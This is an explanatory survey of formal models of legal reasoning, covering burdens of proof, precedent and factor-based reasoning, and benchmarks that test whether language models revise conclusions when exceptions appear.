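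The tactical burden is heavier for the party that also has the burden of persuasion. The prosecution has to remove reasonable doubt about self-defence, whereas the defence only has to restore it. In the contract case, if two witnesses say that the defendant accepted the offer, she only has to make the court doubt their word, because the plaintiff has to prove acceptance, but to win on insanity she has to convince the court.

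### Breaking the tie between two experts

In the dispute about whether smoking caused a patient's cancer, argument X is that it did and argument Y is that it did not. They are equally strong, so the grounded extension contains neither. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, break such ties in two stages. They first label every argument "in", "out" or "undecided", following the grounded extension. They then keep the "in" and "out" labels and reconsider the undecided arguments.

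Let A be an undecided argument for φ. Its opponents are the arguments for ¬φ, and its direct sub-arguments are the arguments that supply the conditions of its last rule.

| Burden of persuasion | A is in if | A is out if |
|---|---|---|
| On φ | A is stronger than every opponent that is not out, and all its direct sub-arguments are in | A is not stronger than some opponent that is not out, or some direct sub-argument is not in |
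| On ¬φ | No stronger opponent is in, and no direct sub-argument is out | A stronger opponent is in, or some direct sub-argument is out |
| On neither | Same condition as for a burden on φ | Same condition as for a burden on ¬φ |

An argument that meets neither condition stays undecided. This can happen only in the last row, because in the other two rows the conditions for "in" and "out" are exact opposites.

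Suppose the patient's expert testifies that smoking caused the cancer (argument X), the defendant's expert testifies that it did not (argument Y), and neither argument is stronger. If the patient has to prove causation, X is out because it is not stronger than Y and Y is not out. Y is in because no stronger argument conflicts with it and nobody disputes that the defendant's expert gave the testimony, so the patient loses. If the defendant had to prove that smoking was not the cause, X would be in and Y out. The patient could also win without any change in the burden by showing that the defendant's expert had worked for the tobacco company. This would undercut Y, so Y would be out and X in after the first stage, without using the burden of proof to break a tie.

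The rule also gives a verdict in Doctor Mary's case, where two experts disagreed about whether she followed the guidelines and ASPIC+ could not reach one. If Mary has to prove that she was not negligent, the argument that she was careful is out, and she is liable. The court does not have to decide what she did. Calegari and Sartor describe an optional step that also accepts the claim that she ignored the guidelines, because the finding of negligence rests on it. Leaving that question open seems better, since the court has learned only that Mary could not prove her case. The 2021 model by Calegari, Riveret and Sartor also leaves the question open, and uses a simpler rule: an argument with the burden of persuasion is out if any argument that defeats it is in or undecided.

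Accepting Y raises a similar problem, because failing to prove that smoking caused the cancer does not prove that it didn't. Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, therefore separate default burdens from inverted ones. The party making the main claim has a default burden, and if it fails to meet it, its claim is merely unproved. An inverted burden falls on the other party for a particular point, such as Mary's care, and if that party fails, the court treats the opposite of what it had to prove as true. On this view, X and Y both remain undecided. The patient still loses, but nobody can use the verdict as proof that smoking didn't cause the cancer. This matters whenever a second claim depends on the first, as it did for the acquitted defendant who wanted compensation.

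### Standards of proof in Carneades

Carneades, a computer model that takes its name from a Greek sceptic philosopher, gives every statement its own standard of proof. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, define three standards, which count only arguments whose premises all hold:

- Scintilla of evidence: at least one argument supports the statement.
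- Best argument: some argument for the statement has priority over every argument against it.
- Dialectical validity: at least one argument supports the statement, and there are none against it.

A statement is acceptable if it meets its standard of proof. The type of each premise determines who has to produce evidence. An ordinary premise, such as the killing in a murder case, needs support from the start. An assumption, such as the validity of the murder statute, holds until somebody questions it. An exception does not affect the argument until the exception is itself acceptable.

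Gordon and colleagues run a version of the same murder trial under California law. Every statement starts with the scintilla standard, so one witness who says the victim attacked the accused is enough to make self-defence acceptable and the murder charge unacceptable. The user then changes the standard for self-defence to reflect the prosecution's burden of persuasion. Under the new standard, self-defence is acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. Another witness then says that the accused could have run away, but neither witness has priority over the other, so self-defence remains acceptable and the charge still fails.

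In a civil case about the same killing, the defendant would have to prove self-defence, and the same tie would defeat that claim. Gordon and colleagues compare O. J. Simpson's trials, in which he was acquitted of murder and later lost a civil case over the same deaths, although self-defence was not the issue there.

A later version of Carneades gives arguments numerical weights. A statement meets the "preponderance of the evidence" standard if some argument for it outweighs every argument against it. For "clear and convincing evidence", that argument must also exceed a minimum weight and outweigh each opposing argument by a minimum margin. "Beyond reasonable doubt" adds a maximum weight for the opposing arguments.

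Prakken and Sartor object that the law assigns a standard of proof to the party with the burden, not to a statement. If self-defence is acceptable at the end of the trial, then in Carneades the accused counts as having met a burden of persuasion he never had. Prakken and Sartor instead make the standard part of the definition of defeat. One argument strictly defeats another only if it is stronger by the required margin. Otherwise, the weaker argument can defeat the stronger one in return. Suppose weights run from 0 to 1 and the margin for a criminal case is 0.8. A prosecution argument of 0.95 strictly defeats a self-defence argument of 0.05. At 0.7 against 0.3, the two defeat each other and the court cannot convict. They treat such numbers as shorthand for judgments like "much stronger", not as measurements.

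### PROLEG

Japanese civil law has a theory for such situations, the theory of "presupposed ultimate facts". As Kawasaki, Moriguchi and Takahashi explain, it deals with cases in which a judge has to decide even though evidence is lacking. The computer scientist Ken Satoh went to law school to look for uses for logic programming, and then built a language based on this theory. Satoh, in *PROLEG*, writes general rules and exceptions separately:

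- H ⇐ C₁, …, Cₙ
- exception(H, E)

The party that relies on H must establish the conditions C₁ to Cₙ, and the other party must establish the exception E. PROLEG programs translate directly into Prolog, with "not E" as an extra condition of the rule. Negation as failure then treats the exception as absent if nobody has established it.

In Satoh's example, Alice buys real estate from Bob and later cancels the contract on the ground that she is a minor. But she cancelled only because Bob had threatened her, as he wanted to sell to Charlie at a higher price. Alice now asks for the property. John's case has the same structure, with one more step:

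| Who must establish it | Alice's claim against Bob | Tom's claim against John |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | They agreed on the sale | John culpably damaged the car |
| Defendant | Alice was a minor and cancelled | John lacked capacity |
| Claimant | Bob threatened her into cancelling | The incapacity was John's own fault |
| Defendant | – | It comes from a chronic addiction, with D4 in force |

The threat defeats the cancellation, so the sale is valid and Alice gets the property. If she could not prove the threat, she would lose.

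PROLEG has about 2,500 rules, mainly on contracts. Law graduates from the University of Tokyo checked them against multiple-choice questions from the Japanese bar exams of 2009 to 2022. An earlier project report, *Implementing Japanese Presupposed Ultimate Fact Theory in Logic Programming* (Satoh, 2014), found that the program's reasoning matched lawyers' reasoning on textbook exercises.

These tests cover only the legal rules, because PROLEG starts after the court has decided which facts are proved. It represents which side loses when a fact is missing, but not how much evidence is needed to prove it. For a murder trial, someone would have to enter self-defence as a fact whenever the prosecution had failed to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, even if the court did not believe it had happened.

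### Probability and proof

Standards such as "more probable than not" sound like probabilities, so Sartor's three objections to probability as a general account of legal uncertainty matter more here: there is often no sensible way to get the numbers, it makes little sense to give a legal rule a probability, and people calculate badly with probabilities. In the case of the car that ran Tom over, giving John and Mary a 50 per cent chance each of having been the driver would be just as arbitrary as giving John 40 per cent and Mary 60. Further calculation hides this arbitrariness. Suppose John's chance is put at 40 per cent and Tom has an 80 per cent chance of trouble walking. The chance that Tom will have trouble walking because John ran him over is then 32 per cent, which looks precise but is no more reliable than the 40 per cent used to calculate it.

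Sartor adds that people's habit of adopting one hypothesis at a time suits decisions with only two possible outcomes, such as many verdicts.

The best reply is to use probability only for evidence. A court could estimate how likely each disputed fact is, compare the estimate with a numerical standard, and apply the legal rules to the facts that meet it. No rule would need a probability, so the objection about meaning would no longer apply. The objection about practicability is also weaker, because a jury already makes a rough estimate when it finds one witness much more convincing than another.

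Prakken and Sartor accept much of this in their analysis of the three burdens. Proof would still be defeasible, since new evidence could push a fact back below the standard, and each party could still ask whether it would lose if the trial stopped now. They think probability cannot easily supply the connection between the facts and the rules. The rule on contracts and its exception determine who has to prove acceptance and who has to prove insanity. Some presumptions also rest on fairness rather than likelihood, for example on which party has better access to the information.

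Sartor names two attempts to combine the approaches, by Riveret and colleagues (2012) and by Hunter (2013). Both assign probabilities to premises and work out how likely each argument is to be accepted or rejected.

John's case shows why such a result could not replace the burdens of proof. Suppose that D1 to D3 are in force, that nobody disputes the damage, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that John lacked capacity, including a 30 per cent chance that he lacked it through his own fault. The argument for liability stands if he had capacity (40 per cent) or lost it through his own fault (30 per cent), so it has a 70 per cent chance of standing. But a court that takes the issues one at a time will find that John has proved his incapacity, at 60 per cent, and that Tom has not proved fault, because the chance that John was at fault is only 50 per cent even given the incapacity. John is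 therefore not liable, although the facts that would make him liable are more probable than not.

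## How past cases constrain new ones

The rules in John's case come from a code, but in common-law countries much of the law of contracts, trusts and civil wrongs comes from precedents, past decisions that bind later courts. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away trust property. A court rules that a person who receives such property without paying must return it, even if she knew nothing of the wrong. In a later case, the recipient has also used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because of this difference, even though the earlier ruling, as worded, covers her.

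Lawyers say a court distinguishes a precedent when it narrows the precedent's rule so that the rule doesn't cover the new case. Even courts that can't overrule a precedent may distinguish it, as the English Court of Appeal could with decisions of the House of Lords. But if judges can narrow a rule when they dislike its result, it is hard to see how the rule binds them.

### A household precedent

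In *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) explains the puzzle with two parents, Jack and Jo, who treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. She asks to stay up and watch television, and Jo agrees because Emma is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores but has finished neither his dinner nor his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework.

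Max can object that Jo's decision created a rule that children aged nine or over may stay up. If precedents lay down strict rules, as the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin hold, Max is right. A more common view is that Jack may change the rule, within limits. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, stated two conditions:

1. The change may only add restrictions to the old rule.
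2. The changed rule must still give the original result in the case that created it, and in any later case that relied on it.

Here are three rules that would keep Max from watching television:

| Jack's new rule | Only adds restrictions? | Still lets Emma watch? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged nine or over may watch, unless their homework is unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| Girls may watch | No, it also covers a seven-year-old girl | Yes |
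| Children aged nine or over may watch if they have finished dinner | Yes | No |

Only the first rule meets both conditions, so Jo's decision does limit Jack, who can't refuse Max just because of the dinner. But a judge who changes a rule presumably wants to improve it, and the conditions forbid some improvements. To explain why judges should accept these particular limits, Horty starts from the reasons behind a decision instead of its rule.

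### Factors in HYPO and CATO

A factor is a type of fact that favours one side in a particular kind of legal dispute. The idea grew out of two programs about American trade-secret law, which lets a company sue someone who misuses its secrets. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, describes cases by dimensions, which are features that can favour a side to different degrees, such as the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told the secret to. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s, uses factors that are either present or absent.

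Bench-Capon (2013), in *Arguing with Legal Cases*, lists "three-ply" argument among HYPO's landmark features: one side cites a precedent, the other responds, and the first side replies. Neither HYPO nor CATO declares a winner. In CATO, a party can cite a precedent its side won if the precedent and the new case share a factor favouring that side. The opponent can cite a precedent with the opposite result or distinguish the one cited. To distinguish it, the opponent points to a factor in its own favour that only the new case has, or to a factor in the earlier winner's favour that only the precedent has.

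CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy. Specific factors bear on more general ones, which bear on the issues in the case. For example, deceiving the plaintiff and bribing one of its employees both suggest that the defendant used improper means. Therefore, if the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, the party citing the precedent can play down the difference.

### The reason model

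HYPO and CATO generate arguments, but they don't determine whether a precedent settles a new case. Horty's reason model, which builds on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, adds a test for this. A reason in this model is a set of factors that all favour the same side. As Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, presents the model, a case has three parts, written ⟨X, R, s⟩:

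- X is the set of all the factors in the case.
- R is the reason the court gave, a set of factors from X that favour the winner.
- s is the outcome, a decision for the plaintiff or the defendant.

The decision implies that R outweighs all the factors on the losing side. Let U be a reason for the loser and V a reason for the winner. The decision then creates this priority:

U < V if U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

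A precedent makes reason V outweigh reason U if every factor in U was present in the case and V contains at least the factors in the court's reason. A collection of precedents is inconsistent if it makes two reasons each outweigh the other. If the collection is consistent, a court may make a new decision only if adding it keeps the collection consistent. If this leaves only one possible winner, the outcome is forced.

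The following precedent comes from Prakken (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. The defendant got a secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures to protect it. In the defendant's favour, the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The plaintiff won because of the deception:

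X = {deceived, measures, elsewhere, disclosed}, R = {deceived}, s = plaintiff

This gives {elsewhere, disclosed} < {deceived}, and therefore also {disclosed} < {deceived}.

Suppose a new case contains only deception and disclosure. A court could rule for the defendant only by giving disclosure as its reason. That would create {deceived} < {disclosed}, which contradicts the precedent, so the court must rule for the plaintiff.

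Suppose the product can also be reverse-engineered, so a competitor could discover the secret by taking it apart. A court may rule for the defendant for this reason, creating {deceived} < {reverse-engineerable}. This doesn't contradict the precedent, which did not compare these two factors. The court may also rule for the plaintiff, so the outcome is free. But it still can't rule for the defendant on the basis of the disclosure alone.

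Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, argue that the reason model is compatible with the traditional view that precedents contain rules, as long as those rules are defeasible. For example, a precedent might contain the rule that a plaintiff wins if the defendant deceived it, with a possible exception for reverse engineering.

### Why the two conditions make sense

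Jo's decision about Emma gives being nine or over priority over an unfinished dinner, written {dinner unfinished} < {nine or over}. When Jack refuses Max because Max's homework is unfinished, he adds the priority {nine or over} < {homework unfinished}, which is consistent with Jo's decision. If he refused because Max's dinner was unfinished, he would add {nine or over} < {dinner unfinished}, which contradicts Jo's decision.

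Horty (2015), in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, proves that a court follows Raz and Simpson's conditions exactly when it keeps the priorities consistent. If the court's reason for distinguishing a precedent includes at least one factor that the precedent lacked, the court can narrow the old rule by adding "unless this reason is present" without changing the precedent's result. If the precedent already contained the whole reason, the same addition would reverse that result, and the new priority would contradict the old one.

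This answers Horty's question about why courts should accept these limits. The limits stop later courts from contradicting how earlier courts weighed the reasons before them, but leave later courts free to weigh new combinations of reasons. It also explains why a lower court may distinguish a decision it cannot overrule, since the higher court did not consider the new factor.

But any new factor favoring the side that lost the earlier case frees the court, however weak that factor is. A judge who thinks the trust case was wrongly decided might try to distinguish it from a later case because the later one involves land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a difference should count only if it justifies the opposite result better than the original facts did. In the reason model, much of this judgment is left to whoever decides whether "involves land" is a factor at all.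 Prakken notes that models of this kind determine what precedents require, not how to weigh the arguments when a court is free.

### When only the result counts

Under the result model, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it contains all the factors that favoured the winner and no new ones for the loser. The model ignores the reason the court gave. It resembles Arthur Goodhart's view that a precedent's force comes from its material facts and outcome rather than from the court's stated reasons.

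The two models give different answers when the new case lacks a factor that favoured the winner of the past case but was not part of the court's reason. The second row below shows such a case, in which the plaintiff took no security measures.

| Factors in the new case | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived, measures, elsewhere | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| Deceived, disclosed | Plaintiff must win | Free |
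| Deceived, measures, disclosed, reverse-engineerable | Free | Free |

The result model is the special case of the reason model in which every court's reason includes all the factors favouring the winner. Its advantage is that nobody has to identify the court's reason, which judges often leave unclear. But it fits legal practice less well, because lawyers usually treat the court's ruling as the binding part of a decision. The court's reasoning also helps to determine which facts are material. In the trust case, the material fact might be that the recipient paid nothing, that she paid less than a reasonable price, or that the trustee could have got more elsewhere. All three are true of a gift, but they would have different consequences for a recipient who paid a little.

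### Checking whether an outcome is forced

Applying the definition of the reason model directly would mean testing every reason a court could give for the other side. Prakken proves that there is a simpler way when the precedents are consistent. An outcome is forced exactly when at least one precedent with that outcome meets two conditions:

1. The new case contains every factor in the precedent's reason.
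2. The precedent contains every factor in the new case that favours the other side.

A factor that violates either condition is a relevant difference. The result model replaces the precedent's reason in the first condition with all the factors that favoured the winning side.

Prakken adds a second precedent, in which the defendant had bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. The court found for the defendant because of the last two factors combined. The factors in a new case are bribery, security measures, disclosure and reverse engineering.

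| Precedent | Factors missing from the new case | Opposing factors that are new |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff won because of deception | Deceived | Reverse-engineerable |
| Defendant won because of availability elsewhere and disclosure | Elsewhere | Measures |

Neither precedent forces an outcome. Prakken proves that when two precedents have opposite outcomes and both differ from the new case, neither set of differences contains the other, so this comparison can't identify a closer precedent to follow. Counting the differences wouldn't identify one either, because a single factor can outweigh several.

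### Months abroad and shares of income

Factors that are only present or absent can't represent the difference between telling five outsiders a secret and telling 5,000. Several researchers have therefore extended the reason model to dimensions. Prakken tests these extensions on the question of whether a person who moved abroad for a while has changed tax residence. More months abroad and a larger share of income earned there both favour finding that it has changed.

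In the precedent, the taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of their income there. The court found a change of residence and ruled that 12 months abroad were enough. In the new case, the taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 per cent of their income there. Under the version of the reason model that Horty published in 2019, the precedent does not require the court to find a change, because 24 months is less than 30. This seems wrong, since the earlier court ruled that 12 were enough. Horty showed that this version gives the same results as the result model, and revised it in 2020.

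In Adam Rigoni's 2018 version, each dimension has a switching point between the values that favour one side and those that favour the other. For example, 18 months or more might favour a change of residence, and six months or fewer might count against it. Prakken objects that these values are often hard to set in advance. Few would dispute that 60 per cent favours a change more than 50 per cent does, but whether it favours a change at all may depend on the rest of the case. Horty's approach has a milder form of this problem, because it takes reference values from individual decisions.

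Prakken's alternative requires only an ordering of the values on each dimension, which is uncontroversial. A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if that case is at least as favourable to the outcome on every dimension in the court's rule. For example, if the rule requires only 12 months abroad for a change of residence, a taxpayer who spent 24 months abroad has changed residence even if they earned just 50 per cent of their income there.

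This alternative is easier to apply, but it doesn't let a later court make exceptions based on anything the rule leaves out. The court can't treat the lower share of income as an exception, although it could in Rigoni's version if values below 60 per cent counted against a change. Prakken considers letting courts distinguish a precedent on any dimension that its rule omits, but then even a higher share of income would be grounds for refusing to follow it. If only less favourable values count, the rule in effect has to include every dimension. The alternative therefore seems best suited to decisions in which the court meant its threshold to settle the matter, and less suited to areas where courts rely mainly on distinguishing precedents.

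### Who chooses the factors

Somebody must list the factors before any of these calculations can start. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely, if ever, refer to factors explicitly, and that their own model takes the court's reason as given. In *AA-RM Wrestling*, Rigoni (2021) points out that the reason model doesn't specify how to extract factors or reasons from a judgment, and that coding cases by hand gives the modeller a chance to "rig the game".

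The choice of factors can determine the outcome. Suppose an analyst records deception and bribery as one factor, "improper means". The first trade-secret precedent then requires a decision for the plaintiff in a new case with bribery and disclosure, whereas with separate factors it leaves the outcome open. Combining the factors also makes the first and second precedents contradict each other, because one ranks improper means above the combination of availability elsewhere and disclosure, and the other ranks it below.

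Horty and Bench-Capon reply that analysts don't have to invent factors from nothing. Judges sometimes repeat standard phrases, such as "imminent danger", and CATO's developers also used a legal treatise, the *Restatement of Torts*. Studies found CATO's approach effective for teaching law students to reason with cases. Rigoni recommends testing models on many cases, since almost any theory can explain one well-chosen example. These are good reasons to think careful analysts can find useful factors in a well-studied area of law, but they don't show that two analysts would choose the same ones. This problem also matters for language models that argue from precedent, which a later section covers.

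Researchers also disagree about the middle levels of hierarchies like CATO's. Bench-Capon argues that the issues at the top are part of the law, but the general factors between the issues and the specific factors are only analysts' tools, so decisions about them shouldn't bind anyone. Canavotto and Horty (2023) reply in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* with another request to Jo. Emma wants ice cream. She folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she threw toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma behaved at home, because folding her clothes counts as tidying her room, but misbehaved at school. Jo allows the ice cream because behaving at home matters more.

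Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. He too behaved at home and misbehaved at school. If decisions about general factors are binding, Jack has to say yes. If only the specific factors count, Emma's case establishes only that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive, so Jack may refuse.

Leaving out the middle levels can also create constraints. Suppose Jo had instead decided that Emma did not misbehave at school, because handing in her homework mattered more than being inattentive. A record of the specific factors alone would still rank folding clothes above inattention. A child who folded his clothes, was inattentive and handed in no homework would have to get ice cream, even though Jo never weighed good behaviour at home against bad behaviour at school.

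Canavotto and Horty accept that Bench-Capon may be right about the general factors in CATO. Their examples are convincing when the court itself states its findings on such questions. If an analyst added the middle levels later, there is much less reason to treat them as binding.

### When courts reinterpret a precedent

Courts sometimes reinterpret an earlier court's reason. In an example from Mullins, an airline refuses to let a passenger board with a dog. The dog poses a safety or hygiene risk, but it is a leashed assistance animal. The court finds discrimination because the dog is an assistance animal. A later passenger has an assistance dog that poses the same risk but is not on a leash. Under the reason model, this passenger must win. The later court could avoid that result by reinterpreting the precedent as a decision about leashed assistance animals.

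Mullins gives a real example from English law. Under the doctrine of common employment, employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. The 1980 decision that narrowed *Monge* to dismissals involving public policy looks similar.

If courts can reinterpret precedents without limit, they can eventually expand every precedent's reason to include all the factors that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then imposes the same constraints as the result model, so courts' stated reasons no longer add constraints of their own.

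One reply is to treat the missing leash as a new factor favouring the airline, which turns the reinterpretation into ordinary distinguishing. This works in the dog example, but the absence of a factor doesn't always favour the other side. In a trade-secret case, for instance, a lack of bribery need not help the defendant, even though bribery helps the plaintiff. The court may also not know whether the dog was on a leash.

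Horty replies that such a reinterpretation is a form of overruling. Distinguishing a precedent adds priorities and removes none, but reinterpreting the airline precedent removes {risk} < {assistance animal} and keeps only {risk} < {assistance animal, leash}. Mullins largely agrees but calls this "constrained overruling", because ordinary overruling would remove both priorities. Mullins therefore suggests limiting the practice to courts with the power to overrule. The reason in the precedent would still bind lower courts.

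Other precedents can also make reinterpretation harder. Suppose another court gave the same reason in a case where the passenger had bought a ticket for an assistance dog that was not on a leash. If a court had to reinterpret both cases in the same way, it couldn't add the leash to the reason, because the second dog had none. Mullins considers requiring courts to do this whenever two cases share a reason and at least one opposing factor, but is inclined to see it as a matter of coherence rather than a strict legal limit. A court could still read one case as depending on the leash and the other on the ticket, but it would struggle to give a principled justification.

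## Do models withdraw a conclusion when an exception appears

A language model given the first two rows of the liability table should answer that John is liable. When it is then told that he lacked capacity, it should answer that he is not. Researchers use these questions because a model can do well at deduction and still get the second answer wrong. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArgGYM* that lawyers and doctors need this kind of reasoning. A solver can also compute the right answers, so researchers can generate thousands of questions without people labelling each one.

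A model can fail in three ways. It can miss the exception and treat John's incapacity as irrelevant. It can identify that incapacity weakens the case against John but still answer that he is liable. Or it can revise too much, for example by excusing John when the new fact is that Mary lacked capacity. An overall accuracy score doesn't separate these failures.

### Disagreement about the right answers

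The right answer to some questions depends on which logic one uses. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) includes a puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are presumably doves, Republicans are presumably hawks, and both doves and hawks are presumably politically active. If nobody can be both a dove and a hawk, the two labels conflict as the two experts' testimony did. The grounded extension then doesn't settle whether Nixon is politically active, but he is politically active in every preferred extension. Kirkpatrick and Sterken leave this puzzle out of their main score, which covers only patterns they consider uncontroversial.

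People do not always accept patterns of inference that logicians consider uncontroversial. Suppose dogs have four legs, dogs are hairy, and Fido is a dog with three legs. Logicians conclude that Fido is presumably hairy, because his missing leg has nothing to do with his coat. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments by Elio and Pelletier in which people often resisted such conclusions about individuals who were already exceptions to another default. A model that does not conclude that Fido is hairy is marked wrong, but it may be reasoning as many people do. This is less of a problem in John's case, where D1 to D4 and their ranking determine the answers.

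### The older tests

Researchers still use four tests from before 2025:

- δ-NLI (2020) asks whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion in everyday language.
- LogicNMR (2022) gives a model explicit default rules and then updates the facts.
- BoardgameQA (2023) contains contradictory information and a ranking of its sources.
- Belief-R (2024) asks a question, adds new evidence and checks whether the model changes its answer when it should.

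A model answering a δ-NLI-style question about John might have to decide whether the news that he had fainted at the wheel strengthens or weakens the conclusion that he will have to pay for the car.

Deveci and colleagues ran all four tests, and a newer one called DEFREASING, on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. The scores below are from before they trained it on defeasible reasoning, which the next section covers.

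| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| LogicNMR | 94.1% |
| BoardgameQA | 92.8% |
| δ-NLI | 82.4% |
| DEFREASING | 70.0% |
| Belief-R | 49.9% |

LogicNMR and BoardgameQA state their rules, exceptions and priorities explicitly, and even a small model now nearly solves them. They are no longer very useful for comparing good models.

The Belief-R score is the average of two accuracies, one for questions where the model should keep its conclusion and one for questions where it should withdraw it. Qwen3.5-4B got 97.3 per cent of the first kind right and 2.4 per cent of the second. A model that never withdrew a conclusion would score 50. Deveci and colleagues also ran a sample of the test on twelve models and settings, some much larger, and all scored between 48.2 and 50.6.

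This apparently severe failure to revise is suspiciously uniform. Several of the same models scored about 98 per cent on LogicNMR, where they also had to take account of new facts. Models may revise only when a text makes the exception explicit, or they may not treat the new premises in Belief-R as reasons to give up the conclusion, as the answer key requires. The score is consistent with either explanation.

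### Missing the exception

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tests whether models recognise how new information affects a conclusion. A typical question starts with the premises that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat, and concludes that Wumoxes sleep in trees. "Wumox" is an invented word, so the model can't rely on prior knowledge of the animal. The model then gets one new piece of information and has to answer whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected.

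| New information | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees | More likely |
| Koalas are not cats, but they sleep in trees | More likely |
| Cheetahs are cats, but they do not sleep in trees | Less likely |
| Dogs are not cats, and they do not sleep in trees | No effect |
| Cats sleep in beds | No effect |

In some questions the Wumox is itself a cheetah. The rule that cheetahs do not sleep in trees then removes the conclusion altogether, as John's incapacity does, because a rule about cheetahs takes precedence over a rule about cats.

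Allaway and McKeown built about 95,000 such questions from 8,726 general statements about animals and tested 12 models, averaging the results over three wordings of the instructions. The table shows five models' accuracy on four kinds of question. The two GPT models answered a smaller set.

| Model | Leopards sleep in trees | Cheetahs do not, and a Wumox is a cat | Cheetahs do not, and a Wumox is a cheetah | Dogs do not |
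|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 63% | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Mistral | 87% | 28% | 49% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Llama 2 and Mistral often missed the exception even when it applied directly to the Wumox. The other three models almost always caught it there, but Llama 3 hardly ever recognised that dogs were irrelevant, and the GPT models answered "no effect" far too often. No model scored above 0.64 on macro-F1, an overall measure that gives the three possible answers equal weight.

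Most models also answered "less likely" more often when the new information contained the word "not". Exceptions usually contain a negation, so a model can get some of these questions right by reacting to the word.

The answer key is less reliable for some questions than for others. People who labelled 390 of the questions agreed with the key 79 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 96 per cent without questions like the ones about koalas and cheetahs. One disputed exception was "moose that have lost their teeth", given as a counterexample to the rule that moose have teeth. It is reasonable to think that one moose losing its teeth has no bearing on whether other moose have them.

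Qwen3.5-4B scored 70 per cent on this test, but it got 99.7 per cent of the exceptions right, so the low score is not evidence that it misses them. Nearly all its errors were on questions about supporting cases, such as leopards, of which it got only 5.4 per cent right. A reader who thinks the conclusion already follows from the rule about cats could easily answer that one more tree-sleeping cat adds nothing.

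Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 yes-or-no questions for each pattern and matching versions that used invented words. On the 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 per cent. Seven models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and three scored far below it. When the premises stated that Tweety was a bird and did not fly, the models correctly declined, on average 87 per cent of the time, to conclude that Tweety flies.

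But a model can answer correctly without understanding that a rule has exceptions. If cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, we can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but we can't deduce it, because Chuck could be an exception. On questions of this form, the models averaged 80 per cent when asked whether the inference was reasonable and only 25 per cent when asked whether the conclusion followed deductively. Most of them wrongly accepted the deduction, as if the premise were about all cats. A model that reads every default as a strict rule still gets the first question right, so the high scores on simple inferences overstate how well these models understood defaults.

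These questions also contain at most a few rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that eight models fail systematically on longer chains, where an exception has its own exception. A later section describes these failures.

### Noticing the exception but keeping the old answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tests separately whether a model notices an exception and whether it acts on it. A program generates conversations about invented things with names like Kitylu and Atool. Each conversation starts with default rules and a hypothesis, then reveals one new fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the hypothesis holds. In conversations about default rules, it also answers whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. The program computes the right answer at every step.

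In John's case, the first question would be whether he is liable, and the second would be whether his incapacity strengthens or weakens the claim that he is liable.

Sadhu and colleagues had nine models answer 18,390 questions in 900 conversations, then examined the cases where a model had just answered "yes" and the next fact defeated the hypothesis. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of these facts as weakening the hypothesis, but it gave the right new answer only 20.3 per cent of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 per cent. This gap could be a serious problem in legal work, because a reader might see a correct remark about John's incapacity and trust the wrong verdict that comes with it.

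The table compares accuracy after supporting facts with accuracy after defeating ones, counting only cases where the model had just answered "yes". A gap of 94 points means the model was almost always right when it could keep its answer and almost always wrong when it had to change it. "Inheritance" refers to questions about whether members of a category share its properties, as in DEFREASING.

| Model | Gap on default rules | Gap on inheritance |
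|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 point | 7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 points | 36 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 points | 25 points |

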